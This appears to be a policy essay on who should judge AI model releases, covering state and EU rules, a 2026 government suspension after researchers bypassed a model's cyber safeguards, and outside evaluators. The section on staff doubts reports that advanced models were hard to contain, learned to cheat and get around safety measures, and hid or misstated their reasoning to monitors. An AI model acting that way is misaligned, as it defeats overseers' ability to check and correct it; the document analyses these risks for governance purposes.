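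| Rule | Must the developer make a case for safety? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, by criteria it sets and with a safety margin | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | No, it must publish a framework and follow it | State enforcement after a violation |
| New York RAISE Act (2027) | No, it must publish a framework and follow it | State enforcement after a violation |
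| Illinois SB 315 (2027) | No, but it must submit to audits | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

None of the four requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model with incomplete evidence.

### The government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's release decision without using any of these laws. After Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, the government used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology, to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone. By the time Fable 5 returned, the company had trained a classifier that blocked the researchers' method.

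The government objected to a failed safeguard. It did not need to determine whether the model had crossed a capability threshold, and one demonstration was enough. The company then had to fix the problem while its product was off the market, which is close to the view that danger must be ruled out.

The episode was a flawed way to judge a release. The government had not published a standard for Anthropic to test against beforehand, and it acted before it had time to check whether weaker models could find the same flaws. It also relied on export controls, which could distinguish users only by nationality, and nationality had little to do with whether a user was dangerous.

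But the episode weakens the argument that outsiders are always too slow. The government acted within days, on evidence that another company's researchers had found and Anthropic's testers had missed. A better procedure would be just as fast, but would also follow a published standard and give the developer a chance to reply.

### Doubts among the companies' own staff

Employees see evidence that regulators and reviewers don't. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

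They worried more about controlling the models than about customers misusing them. The sources said unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can also teach it to cheat, including by getting around safety measures. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it.

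If this is right, it affects every view about the burden of proof. To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer relies on the model performing as well as it can in tests, and often reads its reasoning to check that it did. Test results and the model's reasoning both become weaker evidence as models get better at deception. An outside reviewer would have the same problem.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of one recent model to improve security. Six days after the report, Eadicicco wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

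The sources are anonymous, and some do not work at either company, so it is hard to know how many employees share these doubts or how closely they have worked with the models. Some sources also fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety, but outsiders can't check the executives' motives. Still, the companies did not dispute in their replies that the remaining work is hard, and the pause suggests that Anthropic's leaders took at least some of the same concerns seriously.

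Some insiders favor keeping the most powerful models inside the companies and selling only products built with them. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but companies now publish most of their evidence, including system cards, when they release a model. Without a release, the staff and a few evaluators might be the only people who know what a model can do.

### Would an outside judge do better?

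The main reason to want an outside reviewer is that a company's incentives differ from the public's, but an outsider can also catch honest mistakes. Suppose a company overlooks a serious problem in 20% of its assessments and an outside reviewer would overlook it in 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the problem in only 6% of cases. If the reviewer sees only the company's own tests, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could be as high as 20%. A reviewer who can run new tests or talk to the staff is therefore much more useful than one who only reads a finished report.

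Such a reviewer might have found Anthropic's failure to run its biology classifiers for contractors. Someone without special knowledge of biology could have found it by sending test requests through each route into the model and checking whether the classifiers responded.

Outside reviews have been slow. METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report 67 days after the report came out, and its review of the automated research section after 83 days. By the time the second review appeared, the report's information was almost four months old, and Anthropic released a stronger model four days later. A review that takes this long can only inform later decisions.

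Part of the delay is avoidable. The slower review was part of a much larger investigation, and METR has completed shorter evaluations before a model's release. Evaluators who already work inside a company can follow a model through training instead of starting when the company has finished. They could also agree on the standard in advance, so that they only have to compare the results with it on release day.

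**Scarce expertise.** Money is becoming less of an obstacle. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. People who understand both virology and the ways AI tests mislead are harder to find, especially if they can't work for a developer. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that METR's new access also requires expertise and repeatable tests to be useful.

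The people who do have the expertise may depend on the companies for money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it and admits in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Companies also pay the accountants who audit them, but accountants work to established standards and can lose their licenses. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A paid evaluator without such standards can still find mistakes, but its approval should carry less weight than its criticism.

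Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Detailed results of a biology test could help an attacker, and training methods could help a careless rival. Information can also leak from outside evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, although the key was only for public models and METR believed no sensitive information was exposed.

An evaluator can publish its conclusion and keep the evidence secret, as METR did in November. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers learned that Anthropic had withheld most of the best evidence. They still had to trust METR's conclusion, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone.

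These difficulties are good reasons to limit what the outside judge decides, but not to leave the decision entirely to the developer. A regulator that repeated every test would need more virologists than anyone can hire, and a single evaluator with an absolute veto could make serious mistakes. A workable version might let evaluators delay a release for a short, fixed period if the developer has not met a standard it published in advance. The developer's leaders could overrule the evaluators, but would have to explain why publicly.

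Some company leaders now want governments to require outside checks. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development. A law would stop a company with something to hide from refusing outside review, as it can when review is voluntary.

In a week, a reviewer could check that the company set Model H's alert line before it saw the score of 0.82, try to break the safeguards, and confirm that they cover every way of accessing the model. A week is too short to replace the missing trial or settle whether the model is over CB-1, but the reviewer could hold a sealed copy of the company's plan for each possible trial result and publish it on the day the trial ends.
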